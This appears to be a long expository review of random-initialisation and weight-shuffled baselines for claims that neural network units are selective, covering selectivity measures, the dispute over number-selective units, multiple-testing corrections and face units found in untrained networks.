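# Random-initialisation and weight-shuffled baselines for claims that neural network units are selective

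## What it means to call a unit selective, and why the claim needs a comparison

A unit, or single element, of an artificial neural network is selective if it tends to respond more strongly to one kind of input than to others. Researchers often report the percentage of units in a layer that are selective for faces, for a certain number of dots, or for text in a certain language. To judge such a percentage, they need a null model, which is a comparison case that lacks the claimed property but keeps chosen others. A common choice is a network of the same design whose weights have no learned structure, either because they are newly generated random numbers or because the trained weights have been shuffled.

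### Units, layers and channels

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each element of a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The result is the element's activation, or its response to that input. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them in small steps so that the final output comes closer to a target, such as the right label for an image or the next word of a text.

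A unit is one scalar output inside a network. In a language model, it is usually a single neuron, which has one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

Units are harder to count in convolutional networks, which most work on face and number units uses. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, and the outputs of one filter form a map called a channel. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, count each position in each channel as a separate unit, because they found that units with the same filter differed in selectivity across positions. They studied AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, or 43,264 units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, count a whole channel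 as one unit, which gives the same layer 256 units. The percentage of units that are selective therefore measures something different under each definition, even in the same network.

### How researchers score a unit

A selective unit is one whose response to a concept's stimuli exceeds its response to other stimuli by a stated criterion. Many criteria start from d-prime, the difference between the unit's mean responses to two classes divided by their common standard deviation:

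$$d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma}$$

*Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) scores units this way for faces over non-face objects. The face selectivity index (FSI) that Baek and colleagues took from research on monkeys has the same form, with an average of the two variances in place of a common one:

$$\mathrm{FSI} = \frac{\mu_{face} - \mu_{nonface}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{face}^2 + \sigma_{nonface}^2)/2}}$$

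If a unit's responses to 200 face images have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and its responses to 200 other images have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the average variance is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5. Its square root is about 0.71, so the d-prime is 0.4/0.71, or 0.57. The unit counts as selective with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with a cut-off of 1. If both sets of responses follow a bell curve, a random face image produces a stronger response than a random non-face image about 66% of the time, so the unit does prefer faces, but its responses to the two sets overlap considerably.

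Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used an index that does not depend on the spread of responses at all. It takes the class with the highest mean response and compares that mean with the mean for all other classes:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If responses are never negative, the index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. The unit in the example scores 0.4/2.2, or 0.18.

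Other researchers replace the score with a significance test. The t statistic divides the difference in means by its standard error, so with *n* images per class it equals d-prime times √(*n*/2). The unit above has a t of 5.7 and passes easily at p < 0.001, although it failed the d-prime cut-off of 1. A rank-sum test pools all the responses, ranks them and checks whether the face images rank higher than expected by chance. Because it uses ranks instead of raw values, it suits units with many responses of exactly zero, which do not follow a bell curve. Baek and colleagues called a unit face-selective if its response to faces was higher than to non-face classes by a rank-sum test at P < 0.001.

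Claims about number need a more elaborate criterion, because a picture with more dots usually has more ink in it as well. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported number-tuned units in a network trained only to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the procedure in the course of criticising it. The images showed 16 different numbers of items, from 1 to 30, in three styles: dots of random size and spacing, dots with constant total area and density, and mixed shapes spread over a constant area. Seven images for each combination made 336 in all. A two-way analysis of variance then splits each response into parts:

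$$R_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the effect of number, β is the effect of style, γ is their interaction (the effect of number differing between styles), and ε is the remaining variation between images. A unit counts as number-selective if the effect of number is significant at p < 0.01 and neither the effect of style nor the interaction is.

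Average precision treats a unit as a search engine. The researcher ranks all inputs by the unit's activation and checks how near the top the concept's examples come:

$$AP = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k \in \text{positives}} \frac{\text{positives among the top } k}{k}$$

*P* is the number of examples of the concept, and the sum runs over the ranks at which they appear. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, scored language-model neurons this way on 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, twelve for each of five traits. A perfect unit scores 1, and a unit that ordered the statements at random would score about 0.25 on average.

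Bau and colleagues had images with labels for individual pixels and could ask where in the picture a channel responds. They enlarged the channel's map of activations to the size of the labelled image, kept only the places where the enlarged map exceeded the level that marks the channel's top 0.5% of activations, and measured the overlap of this mask with the region that human annotators had labelled, say, "lamp":

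$$IoU = \frac{|\text{mask} \cap \text{label}|}{|\text{mask} \cup \text{label}|}$$

Bau and colleagues sum the intersection and union areas over the data set before dividing, and count a channel as a detector for a concept if the resulting ratio exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is a convention, and they found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but kept the ranking of networks stable.

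### From one unit's score to a percentage

The pass rate is the number of units that meet the criterion divided by the number tested. In the network of Nasr and colleagues, 3,601 of 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer passed, or 9.6%. Researchers also choose which units to include in the denominator. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, 2026) reports that 44% of the neurons in a language model trained mainly on Tamil are selective for Tamil script. A neuron counts as selective if at least 16 of the 20 tokens that activate it most strongly lie in Tamil-script passages. The 44% is a share of "active" neurons, which excludes those whose strongest activation was under 5% of the layer's median.

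Some percentages of selective units tell us nothing about the network because the selection rule fixes how many units are counted. Harada and Hamada mapped where selective neurons lie using the 1,000 top-ranked neurons for each trait. This is a sensible way to choose neurons for further experiments, but it would return 1,000 neurons per trait from any large enough network, trained or not.

When 10% of a layer's units are reported as selective, some of them will have passed the test by chance. Under the number criterion, a unit whose response is unrelated to the images still passes just under 1% of the time, or about 370 units in a layer of 37,632. The significance level gives only a minimum for the comparison, because a unit with random weights still computes a weighted sum of its input. If faces differ from flowers and chairs in any way that remains after the summing, some units will respond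 more to faces.

Baek and colleagues matched their image classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, then tested 100 networks with random weights. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (0.58%) passed the test for face selectivity. Chance alone would account for about 22 at most, since a two-sided test at 0.001 gives a false positive for faces once in 2,000 times. The figure of 250 can't be calculated from the significance level because it also depends on the architecture, the images and the criterion. The only way to find it is to run the same test on a network without the learned structure. If 10% of units pass in a trained network, that is a lot if 1% pass in the comparison network, but not if 10% or 13% do.

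### Three claims that one percentage may carry

"Ten per cent of the units are selective for faces" can mean that these units' responses depend on whether the image shows a face. It can also mean that training produced this dependence, or that the network uses these units to perform its task. Authors easily move from one claim to another, though each needs different evidence.

A unit's apparent dependence on a concept can come from chance, or from picking the best units and scoring them on the same data. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) picked the most concept-selective single neurons in a language model. The neurons' d-prime was about 6 on the stimuli used to pick them and about 2 on fresh stimuli, where several concepts fell below a null built from pseudo-concepts.

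A unit can respond selectively to new images without any training. Baek and colleagues found face units in random networks, and these units also responded more to faces from four image sets that were not used to find them. Their responses therefore depend on faces, or on something that goes with faces across all those sets.

Showing that a unit is selective does not show that the network uses it. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity. In ResNet20, an image classifier, they cut the average selectivity index by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Networks can evidently do without most of their selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. When Wu and colleagues forced the most selective single neurons to a fixed activation, the model produced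 degraded text instead of text about the concept. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did produce text about the concept. Harada and Hamada changed large sets of selective neurons at once. This could shift a simple classifier's predictions from the model's internal state, with success rates above 0.8 for some traits, but the effect on the labels the model generated was weaker and less consistent.

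### Null models

The random-initialisation null is the same architecture with new weights drawn from the distribution used before training. Baek and colleagues drew theirs from distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of units in the previous layer. One draw is not enough, because the number of face units varies widely between networks. Across their 100 networks, the mean was 250 and the standard deviation was 63, whereas it would be about 16 if each unit were face-selective independently of the others. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later study of number units, also averages its untrained results over 100 initialisations.

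The weight-shuffled null is the trained network with its weights randomly rearranged, usually within each layer, so that each layer keeps its trained weight values but not their arrangement. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, permuted the filter weights in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. They called the result "untrained", but Baek and colleagues use that word for networks with fresh random weights, so readers have to check the methods section to see which null a paper used.

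The label-shuffled null leaves the network unchanged and randomly reassigns the stimulus labels. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses this null, keeping the proportions of the labels while breaking their link to the texts. In that paper, "selectivity" means the proportional gain in a classifier's performance over shuffled labels, so it describes the classifier rather than any single unit.

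### How a baseline can mislead

A baseline may be too easy to beat. Kumaresan and colleagues compare their 44% with 2.5% for a network with random weights. That network was a version of Gemma 4, a Google language model, and Tamil script made up 54% of the test tokens under Gemma's tokeniser. If a neuron's 20 strongest activations fell on tokens picked independently at random, at least 16 would be Tamil about 1.5% of the time. The random network's 2.5% is only slightly higher, so almost any network that has learned to tell one script from another should beat it. Three trained Gemma models did, with 14% each.

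The random network also had a different architecture and tokenizer from the Tamil model. With the Tamil model's own tokenizer, 45% of the test tokens were Tamil, and the same calculation gives a floor of about 0.15%, a tenth of Gemma's. The contrast between 44% and 2.5% supports the modest claim that the neurons' preferences are not an accident of random wiring, but it cannot show that training mostly on Tamil produced them. Kumaresan and colleagues say that their controls do not separate the effect of that training from the other differences between the models.

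A baseline can also contain many selective units. Zhang and Wu applied the number criterion to the object-recognition architecture and found that 12.8% of units passed with random weights, against 9.6% after training. Jang and colleagues found 9.58% in their shuffled AlexNet. These rates don't show that training contributed nothing, because the units that pass before training may not be the ones that pass afterwards, and their tuning may have changed. Baek and colleagues found fewer face units in networks trained on images that included faces than in random ones, but the units that passed after training had a higher average selectivity index. Training sometimes raises the count. In *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, which used a regression criterion, a small network had 23 number-sensitive units before learning and 62 after.

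A high baseline also leaves open what the selective units in the random network respond to. Zhang and Wu concluded that the test was at fault, because the share of passing units shrank towards zero as they added images. Jang and colleagues took a similar result as evidence that number sense can arise from random connections before any learning. Chance alone would pass only about 1% of units under this criterion, so the units in both experiments were responding to something in the images, but the two groups disagree about whether it was number.

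## How the statistical test sets the number of selective units

The percentage of units that pass as selective depends on the test as well as the network. Researchers choose how many images to show, how to score each unit and where to put the cut-off before they build any null model. In the dispute over number-selective units, these choices mattered so much that two groups applied the same criterion to the same architecture and came to opposite conclusions.

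### The dispute over number units

Nasr and colleagues trained their network to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. It picked the right category for 49.9% of new photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Their test used seven images for each combination of number and style, and 3,601 units passed it. Each of these units had a preferred number of items, at which its average response was highest, and it responded less the further an image was from that number. More than half of them preferred one or two items.

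The units also resembled neurons in monkeys. Their tuning curves, which plot average response against number, were lopsided on a linear scale and nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic one. A small second network, given only the responses of the units that passed the test, learned to judge whether two images held the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to recognise objects. They added that about 10% of neurons are number-selective in animals without number training, a share similar to that in their network.

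Zhang and Wu repeated the test with between 5 and 100 images per combination. In the trained network, the share of units that passed fell to about 2% at 20 images and to zero at 80. They then tested the same architecture with random weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. In this network, 12.8% of units passed with the original number of images, and this share also fell as they added more. The random network's tuning curves even looked like those of monkey neurons.

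Zhang and Wu also trained a copy of the network to name the number of items in an image, using 9,600 images in the same three styles. It was right for 95.6% of new images of the same kind, and 68.4% of its units passed. About 60% still passed at 100 images per combination, so a high share of units can pass even with many images.

### How many units would pass by chance

Zhang and Wu blamed the original result on the small number of images, 336 for a layer of 37,632 units. But each unit gets its own test, and the chance of a false positive in that test doesn't depend on how many other units are in the layer. For a unit whose response has nothing to do with number or style, the criterion's three conditions (an effect of number at p < 0.01, none of style and none of the interaction) give the chance rate of just under 1%:

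$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0098$$

This treats the three tests as independent, which is nearly true when every combination has the same number of images. Nasr and colleagues found a rate almost ten times as high, and the rate in the random network is 13 times as high, so false positives of this kind can explain only a small part of either result.

Irrelevant units also can't explain the fall to zero. The probability above does not depend on the number of images, so a layer of irrelevant units would have a pass rate of about 1% whether there were 80 images per combination or 8,000. A rate well below 1% therefore means that few units were irrelevant in this sense. Nearly every unit that responded at all must have responded to style or to some mixture of number and style. The calculation is only approximate, because many units have responses of exactly zero and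 the analysis of variance assumes bell-shaped variation. Still, for this error to explain the fall, it would have to make the false-positive rate shrink toward zero as the number of images grew.

### Why more images remove units

The first condition in the criterion requires evidence of an effect, while the other two require only a lack of evidence. With few images, a unit can therefore pass even if its response depends on style, because the test may be too weak to detect the dependence. Adding images makes all three effects easier to detect, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the other two harder.

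Suppose a unit is strongly tuned to number, but its average response also differs slightly between the three styles. Let the variance of the three style averages be 1% of the variance between images of the same number and style. With seven images per combination, the test would detect the style difference only about 16% of the time, so the unit would usually be counted as selective. The test would detect it about 59% of the time with 20 images and more than 99.9% of the time with 80. The unit would therefore be counted as selective less often as images were added, even though its tuning stayed the same. The unit is invented, but this decline is like the one that Zhang and Wu found.

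By contrast, if a unit's response truly did not depend on style, its chance of passing would rise towards 98% (0.99 × 0.99) as the images became numerous enough to detect its tuning to number. The fall to zero in the object-recognition network therefore shows that its units' responses to number varied at least a little with the size, spacing or shape of the items, not that the units lacked tuning to number.

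Zhang and Wu's number-trained network supports this reading. When they made the size of the items 50% more variable than in training, the share of its units that passed the test also fell to zero at 100 images per combination. The network still named the right number for 64.2% of these images, compared with about 6% expected from guessing among 16 numbers, so it contained information about number even though none of its units met the criterion.

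Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found the same mismatch with more realistic pictures. They trained networks of a similar design on computer-generated scenes of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, and tested them with 16,000 images. Only 0.39% of units passed in the network trained to recognise objects, and 0.05% in the network trained on number. Both rates are below the 0.98% of irrelevant units expected to pass. The number-trained network still classified number well, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.57, compared with about 0.06 for guessing.

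Brandes and colleagues suggest that the network represents number in patterns of activity across many units. They may be right, but their pass rates are weak evidence for it. With 16,000 images, the test would reject a unit for a tiny difference between data sets, and one of the data sets contained objects that the network had never seen. A layer could be full of units that respond mainly to number and still have a pass rate close to zero.

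More images do not always lower the share of units that pass the test. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder used the same architecture and criterion with 40 images per combination, and 10.47% of units passed after training, compared with an average of 16.91% before. On Zhang and Wu's curve, the trained rate was already about 2% at 20 images per combination.

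The two experiments differ in ways that could account for this. Nasr and Nieder showed between zero and four items, and the images with no items were the same in every style. They also multiplied the output of every convolutional unit by a random factor with a standard deviation of 0.15, because the empty image would otherwise have produced the same response each time. This noise increases the variation in responses to images of the same kind, which makes small effects of style harder to detect. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

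Noise also weakens the comparison with animals. Nasr and colleagues matched their number of images to the monkey experiments, but a real neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, while the response of a unit in their network did not. Neurons and units could therefore pass the test at similar rates even if they differed in invariance.

### What remains of the critique

Zhang and Wu's comparison with random weights still holds. If 12.8% of units pass the test without training, a rate of 9.6% after training is no evidence that learning to recognise objects creates number-selective units. Later work supports this conclusion. Nasr and Nieder found a higher rate before training than after, and Jang and colleagues found number-selective units in a network with shuffled weights.

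The comparison also undermines the argument from tuning curves. Researchers draw these curves by grouping units by preferred number and averaging their responses. This produces a peak at the preferred number even if the units' preferences arose by chance, and researchers can only tell how much of the peak is real by testing the same units on new images. The gradual decline on either side of the peak needs more explanation, but it also appears in random networks.

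Zhang and Wu were also right that the pass rate depends heavily on the number of images. A figure such as 9.6% holds for a network tested on a particular set of 336 images, and it can only be compared with a null model's pass rate on an equivalent set.

Zhang and Wu's stronger conclusion, that the object-recognition network has no sense of number at all, does not follow. A reviewer objected that a network could represent number across many units even if no single unit is number-selective, and suggested training a simple classifier on the whole layer instead. The same reviewer asked for effect sizes, which show how strongly units respond to number, not just whether the response is significant.

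In a reply published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Zhang and Wu reported that number accounted for an average of 25% of the variance in the passing units' responses with 5 images per combination, but only 8% with 100. The test itself causes some of this drop. With 5 images, number has to account for roughly 13% of the variance to reach p < 0.01, so the units that pass will necessarily look strongly tuned, while with 100 images less than 1% is enough.

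The conference area chair who oversaw the reviews accepted Zhang and Wu's paper for its criticism of the earlier analysis. But the chair was not persuaded by a second claim, that the number-trained network had learned to recognise small numbers at a glance as people do, and asked for more modest wording.

The most recent experiment suggests that the pass rate can also fail to reflect what training does. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, applied the same criterion to AlexNet and found that 7.7% of units passed before training and 5.7% afterwards. The passing units became more sharply tuned, with their average selectivity index rising from 0.57 to 0.95. A classifier reading the network's responses did about equally well before and after training (84.5% and 85.4%) on the simple task of choosing which of two images had more dots.

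Cho and colleagues found a difference between the trained and untrained networks on a harder task. They showed the networks pairs of images with black and white dots and trained a classifier to choose the image with the higher proportion of white dots. When that image had fewer white dots in total, the classifier was right 60.6% of the time with the trained network and 49.9% with the untrained one, which is no better than guessing. Training had made proportion easier to tell apart from number, although slightly fewer units in the trained network passed the test for number.

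### Different measures on the same units

The choice of measure can change the result as much as the number of images does. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 image-recognition network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The first was an index that picks out units that respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images. They call it the face selectivity index, but it differs from the d-prime-like index of the same name that Baek and colleagues used. The others were d-prime with a cut-off of 0.65, a rank-sum test at p < 0.001, and a set of t-tests that required a stronger response to faces than to every other category.

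In some layers the index marked up to 20% of units as face-selective, while none of the other three marked more than 3% in any layer that Lado and Dobs examined. The figure reported for the same network and images could therefore differ by a factor of about seven, depending on which of the four was used.

The measures disagree because the index depends on the ratio of a unit's average responses, while d-prime depends on their difference relative to the standard deviation. Consider a unit that barely responds, averaging 0.02 to faces and 0.01 to other images, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It responds twice as strongly to faces and passes the index, but its d-prime is only 0.2. A second unit with averages of 1.3 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a d-prime of 0.8 and passes that cut-off, although its response to faces is less than one and a half times its response to other images.

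Significance tests also make the number of selective units depend on the number of images, but in the opposite direction from the number criterion. A two-sided t-test at p < 0.001 requires a d-prime of about 0.68 with 50 images per class, 0.33 with 200 and 0.10 with 2,000. As a researcher adds images, weaker preferences become significant and more units count as face-selective. A trained network tested on 2,000 images per class and a random one tested on 50 would have different pass rates even if their units were equally selective.

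The order of the measures changed when Lado and Dobs scored whole channels, summarising each channel's responses by the mean, the maximum or the square root of the summed squares. D-prime then marked the most channels as selective, up to 35%. Using the mean gave fewer selective channels than the other two summaries.

Lado and Dobs compared each measure with a lesion ranking, which orders channels by how much performance drops when they are silenced, to find out which measure best reflected what the network used. The index came closest, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The minus sign probably means agreement, if rank 1 went to the most important channel, but the correlation is weak either way. The other three measures gave rankings similar to one another and unlike the lesion ranking. Lado and Dobs also trained a classifier to identify individual faces from the responses of 96 channels chosen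 by each measure, and all four sets did about equally well. The sets evidently carry similar information about faces, even though the measures rank channels differently.

Their comparison of a trained and an untrained network is directly relevant to null models. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the four measures agreed with one another more in the trained network than in the untrained one, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. Which units count as selective therefore depends more on the measure in the untrained network. The gap between a trained network and its random baseline may also change with the measure, and a researcher who reports only one measure can't tell by how much. This evidence comes from a short conference paper on one architecture and one category.

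Selectivity measures also disagree for objects other than faces. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of object selectivity on a large set of AlexNet units. They note that the measures give different estimates, which has led researchers to different conclusions about when networks learn selective units and what those units do.

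### Correcting for many tests

Testing tens of thousands of units in a layer inevitably produces some false positives. The same reviewer of Zhang and Wu noted that they reported no correction for this, and estimated that 1% of the units identified as number-selective were probably false positives. But 1% is the share of irrelevant units expected to pass the test, not the share of passing units that are irrelevant. If most of the layer were irrelevant, up to about 369 of the 3,601 passing units, or 10%, could be false positives.

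The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 37,632 units and a level of 0.01, each unit would need p < 0.00000027. This makes even one false positive unlikely but discards many real effects. Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, as Lado and Dobs did in their t-tests. In the usual procedure, a researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

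$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *q* is the tolerated share. The first *k* units then pass.

This cut-off depends on the data, so it can differ between two networks being compared. With *q* at 0.05, a network in which 10% of units pass has an effective cut-off of *p* = 0.005, while one in which 1% pass has a cut-off of 0.0005. A unit with *p* = 0.002 would count as selective in the first but not the second. If the trained network has more units with strong effects, the procedure exaggerates the difference between it and the baseline. Using the same fixed cut-off for both networks avoids this.

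Correcting all three tests in the number criterion can also let through some units that previously failed because of style. To pass, a unit must show an effect of number but no effect of style, and a stricter significance level makes both effects harder to detect. It would be better to correct only the test for number and to limit directly how much of the variance style may account for.

No statistical correction can replace a null model, because units in a random network that respond reliably to some image feature will remain significant after correction, given enough images.

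### Units that share a filter

Tests on different units are also not independent, so the 3,601 units that passed can't be counted as 3,601 separate findings. The layer that Nasr and colleagues tested has 768 channels, each with 49 units that share a filter. The filters cover 5 by 5 positions in a map of only 7 by 7, so neighbouring units also share most of their input. If one unit responds to the number of dots, others in its channel probably will too.

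In the random networks of Baek and colleagues, the standard deviation of the face-unit counts was about four times what independent units would give. The variance was therefore about 16 times as large, and the 43,264 units varied as if there were only about 2,700 independent ones. Some of this extra variation comes from the shared filters and some from differences in earlier layers, which affect every unit above them.

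Ignoring this dependence makes small differences look certain. If all the units were independent, the difference between 9.6% and 12.8% would be about 14 standard errors. But Zhang and Wu did not report how much the 12.8% varied across random networks, and the 9.6% comes from a single trained network. Testing more units would make each network's pass rate more precise, but would do little to show how much the rate varies with the starting weights.

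Cho and colleagues treat each network as one observation. They trained 20 copies of AlexNet from different random weights, averaged the results within each copy, and compared each trained network with the same network before training. The sample size is therefore 20, however many units each network contains.

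## The randomly initialised network as a baseline

Randomly initialised networks often contain many more selective units than expected by chance. The features they share with trained networks help explain why.

### What the null keeps and removes

The random-initialisation baseline keeps the trained network's number and size of layers, the connections between them, the sharing of each filter across positions, and the non-linear steps. In most of the networks discussed here, those steps are the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, and pooling, which summarises neighbouring activations, usually by their maximum. Both networks receive the same images, so the input statistics are also the same.

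A randomly initialised network lacks the learned pattern of weights within each filter and the learned fit between filters in successive layers. But it also lacks more general products of training: the mean and spread of the trained weights, the learned biases (constants that units add to their weighted sums of inputs) and the learned settings of normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, show mathematically that the type and position of the normalisation layers affect an untrained classifier's predictions. Some designs spread the predictions over the classes, while others assign nearly all of them to one class. Changing the normalisation in a random network therefore changes the null model.

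### How random weights produce a preference

Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Let Δ be the difference between the average input for faces and the average input for chairs, and let Σ describe how the inputs vary within each class. If the weights *w* are random with a mean of zero, the unit's d-prime and its typical size across units are

$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}(d') \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}}$$

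The approximation holds when the variation within classes is spread over many directions. About half the units prefer faces and half prefer chairs, and the size of the preference depends on how far apart the classes are in the input.

Even a small difference between the class averages can make untrained units appear selective. If the squared distance between the averages is 4% of the total variance within a class, d-prime has a standard deviation of 0.2 across units. With 200 images per class and a two-sided test at p < 0.001, about 7% of units would pass as preferring faces, compared with 0.05% if the classes did not differ.

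Researchers often match their image classes for brightness and contrast, which makes the difference between the average images small, but rectification can bring out other differences. Suppose a filter gives a positive total for an edge that is dark on the left and a negative total for the reverse. If a class contains both kinds of edge equally often, the totals average to zero. After the ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, the average depends on how often and how strongly such edges appear, so two classes with the same brightness but different edges produce different average responses.

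Max pooling then records whether an edge appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, so the response varies less when an object moves slightly. The next layer takes random sums of these outputs, and the process repeats. By chance, some units give large weights to several inputs that respond most strongly to the same class.

Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found that toilet-selective units in the fifth layer of random networks had stronger connections from toilet-selective units in the fourth layer than from other units. Fifth-layer units that responded to toilets from any angle received connections of similar strength from fourth-layer units that preferred different angles.

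Random weights also give each unit its own average level of activity. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved this for very wide networks receiving random data. They also passed photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. Most networks with ReLU and max pooling assigned nearly all the images to one class, whereas those with a symmetrical activation function and average pooling usually split the images about evenly.

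The favoured output is largest for both cats and dogs, so this bias is not selectivity. But it affects how selective a unit appears after rectification. A unit with a low average input responds only to the few images that drive it most, and a slight preference for one class among those images can produce a large ratio between its average responses to the two classes.

### Face units in untrained networks

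The most detailed count of selective units in random networks comes from Baek and colleagues, who found an average of 250 face units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The earlier upper limit of 22 such units by chance was higher than necessary. Under their definition, a face unit must respond more strongly to faces than to every non-face class. Units with no real selectivity would almost never do this, so the number expected by chance is below one.

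The share of face units rose with depth, as the account above predicts. The middle column of the table gives the width of the image region that can affect one unit, calculated from AlexNet's filter sizes. The images are 227 pixels wide.

| Convolutional layer | Region seen by one unit (pixels) | Face-selective units (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.008% ± 0.002% |
| 2 | 51 | 0.047% ± 0.009% |
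| 3 | 99 | 0.491% ± 0.089% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.534% ± 0.103% |
| 5 | 163 | 0.579% ± 0.146% |

The tenfold jump comes between the second and third layers, where the units' receptive fields begin to cover a large part of the image. Their size may not fully explain the jump, because each layer also adds another rectification.

Baek and colleagues then checked whether the units were responding to parts of faces, using scrambled faces, whose pieces are in the wrong places, and "texform" faces, which keep the texture but lose the overall arrangement. The units responded more to intact faces than to either altered kind, and no more to the altered faces than to other objects. However, scrambled faces were also one of the six classes in the main image set. If the selection rule counted them as a non-face class, the units were chosen partly for responding less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, which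 makes that control partly circular. The texform result doesn't have this problem.

The units also preferred four sets of new faces: 50 held-out images from the original set, 16 images from research on monkeys, 50 photographs from another collection and 50 computer-generated faces. In the weakest case the rank correlation was 0.45, so a new face produced a stronger response than a non-face image about 73% of the time.

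Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value, using both bell-shaped and uniform distributions, and the number of face units hardly changed. This check is less demanding than it seems. In a network with only ReLU and pooling, and no biases, doubling every weight in a layer doubles all later responses. Their ranks and d-prime stay the same, so the spread cannot affect the number of face units. The networks in this experiment did have random biases, so the argument is not exact, but a large effect would have been surprising.

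The number of face units did vary with other conditions. The network that Baek and colleagues examined most closely had 465, more than three standard deviations above the average. Their training experiment pooled 4,267 face units from untrained networks, or about 427 per network if they came from the ten networks compared.

### Other concepts

Randomly initialised networks also contain units selective for categories other than faces. The same closely examined network had 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues tested 1,000 categories of photographs and found selective units for 39 of them. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59).

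Cheon and colleagues found the same uneven pattern with computer-drawn furniture and other objects. Across 20 random networks, an average of 565 units in the fifth layer preferred toilets, 339 preferred sofas and 294 preferred monitors. The other six categories averaged 32 units each. A random baseline for one concept therefore can't serve as the baseline for another, even with the same network and test.

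Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty” in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, reported units selective for facial beauty. They used a face generator to vary each face's attractiveness, then applied the number criterion with beauty in place of number and face direction in place of style. In AlexNet's fifth layer, 2.4% of units met the criterion with random weights and 1.39% after training on photographs.

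These rates are modest compared with the criterion's chance rate of just under 1%. The share also fell from the first layer to the fifth, whereas it rose for faces. This suggests that the units responded to simple visual features that the generator changed along with beauty, such as shading or skin texture. The units did help a classifier judge photographs of real women, but those photographs could differ in the same simple ways.

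Selectivity also appears in randomly connected networks of simulated brain cells. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) simulated excitatory and inhibitory cells, with a 20% chance of a connection between any two. The network received irregular pulses averaging 8 or 16 per second, scaled so that its overall activity was the same at both rates. A cell counted as selective if its responses separated the two rates better than they did in 95% of tests with shuffled rate labels.

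About 30% of cells passed the label-shuffled null in one example network, compared with 5% expected by chance, and the share ranged from 14% to 82% across 14 networks. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates to 10 and 20 pulses per second, an average of 22% of all cells gained or lost their selectivity. The cells' preferences were real but depended on which pulse rates were compared. Passing the null therefore shows that a unit's response depends on the stimuli, but not that the unit was trained or wired to detect the concept.

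### Whether the preference carries over to new images

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) reached a different conclusion about random networks in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained a version of AlexNet without labels by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. They then looked for units that responded more to one of four categories (faces, bodies, scenes or words) than to each other category in a set of greyscale images.

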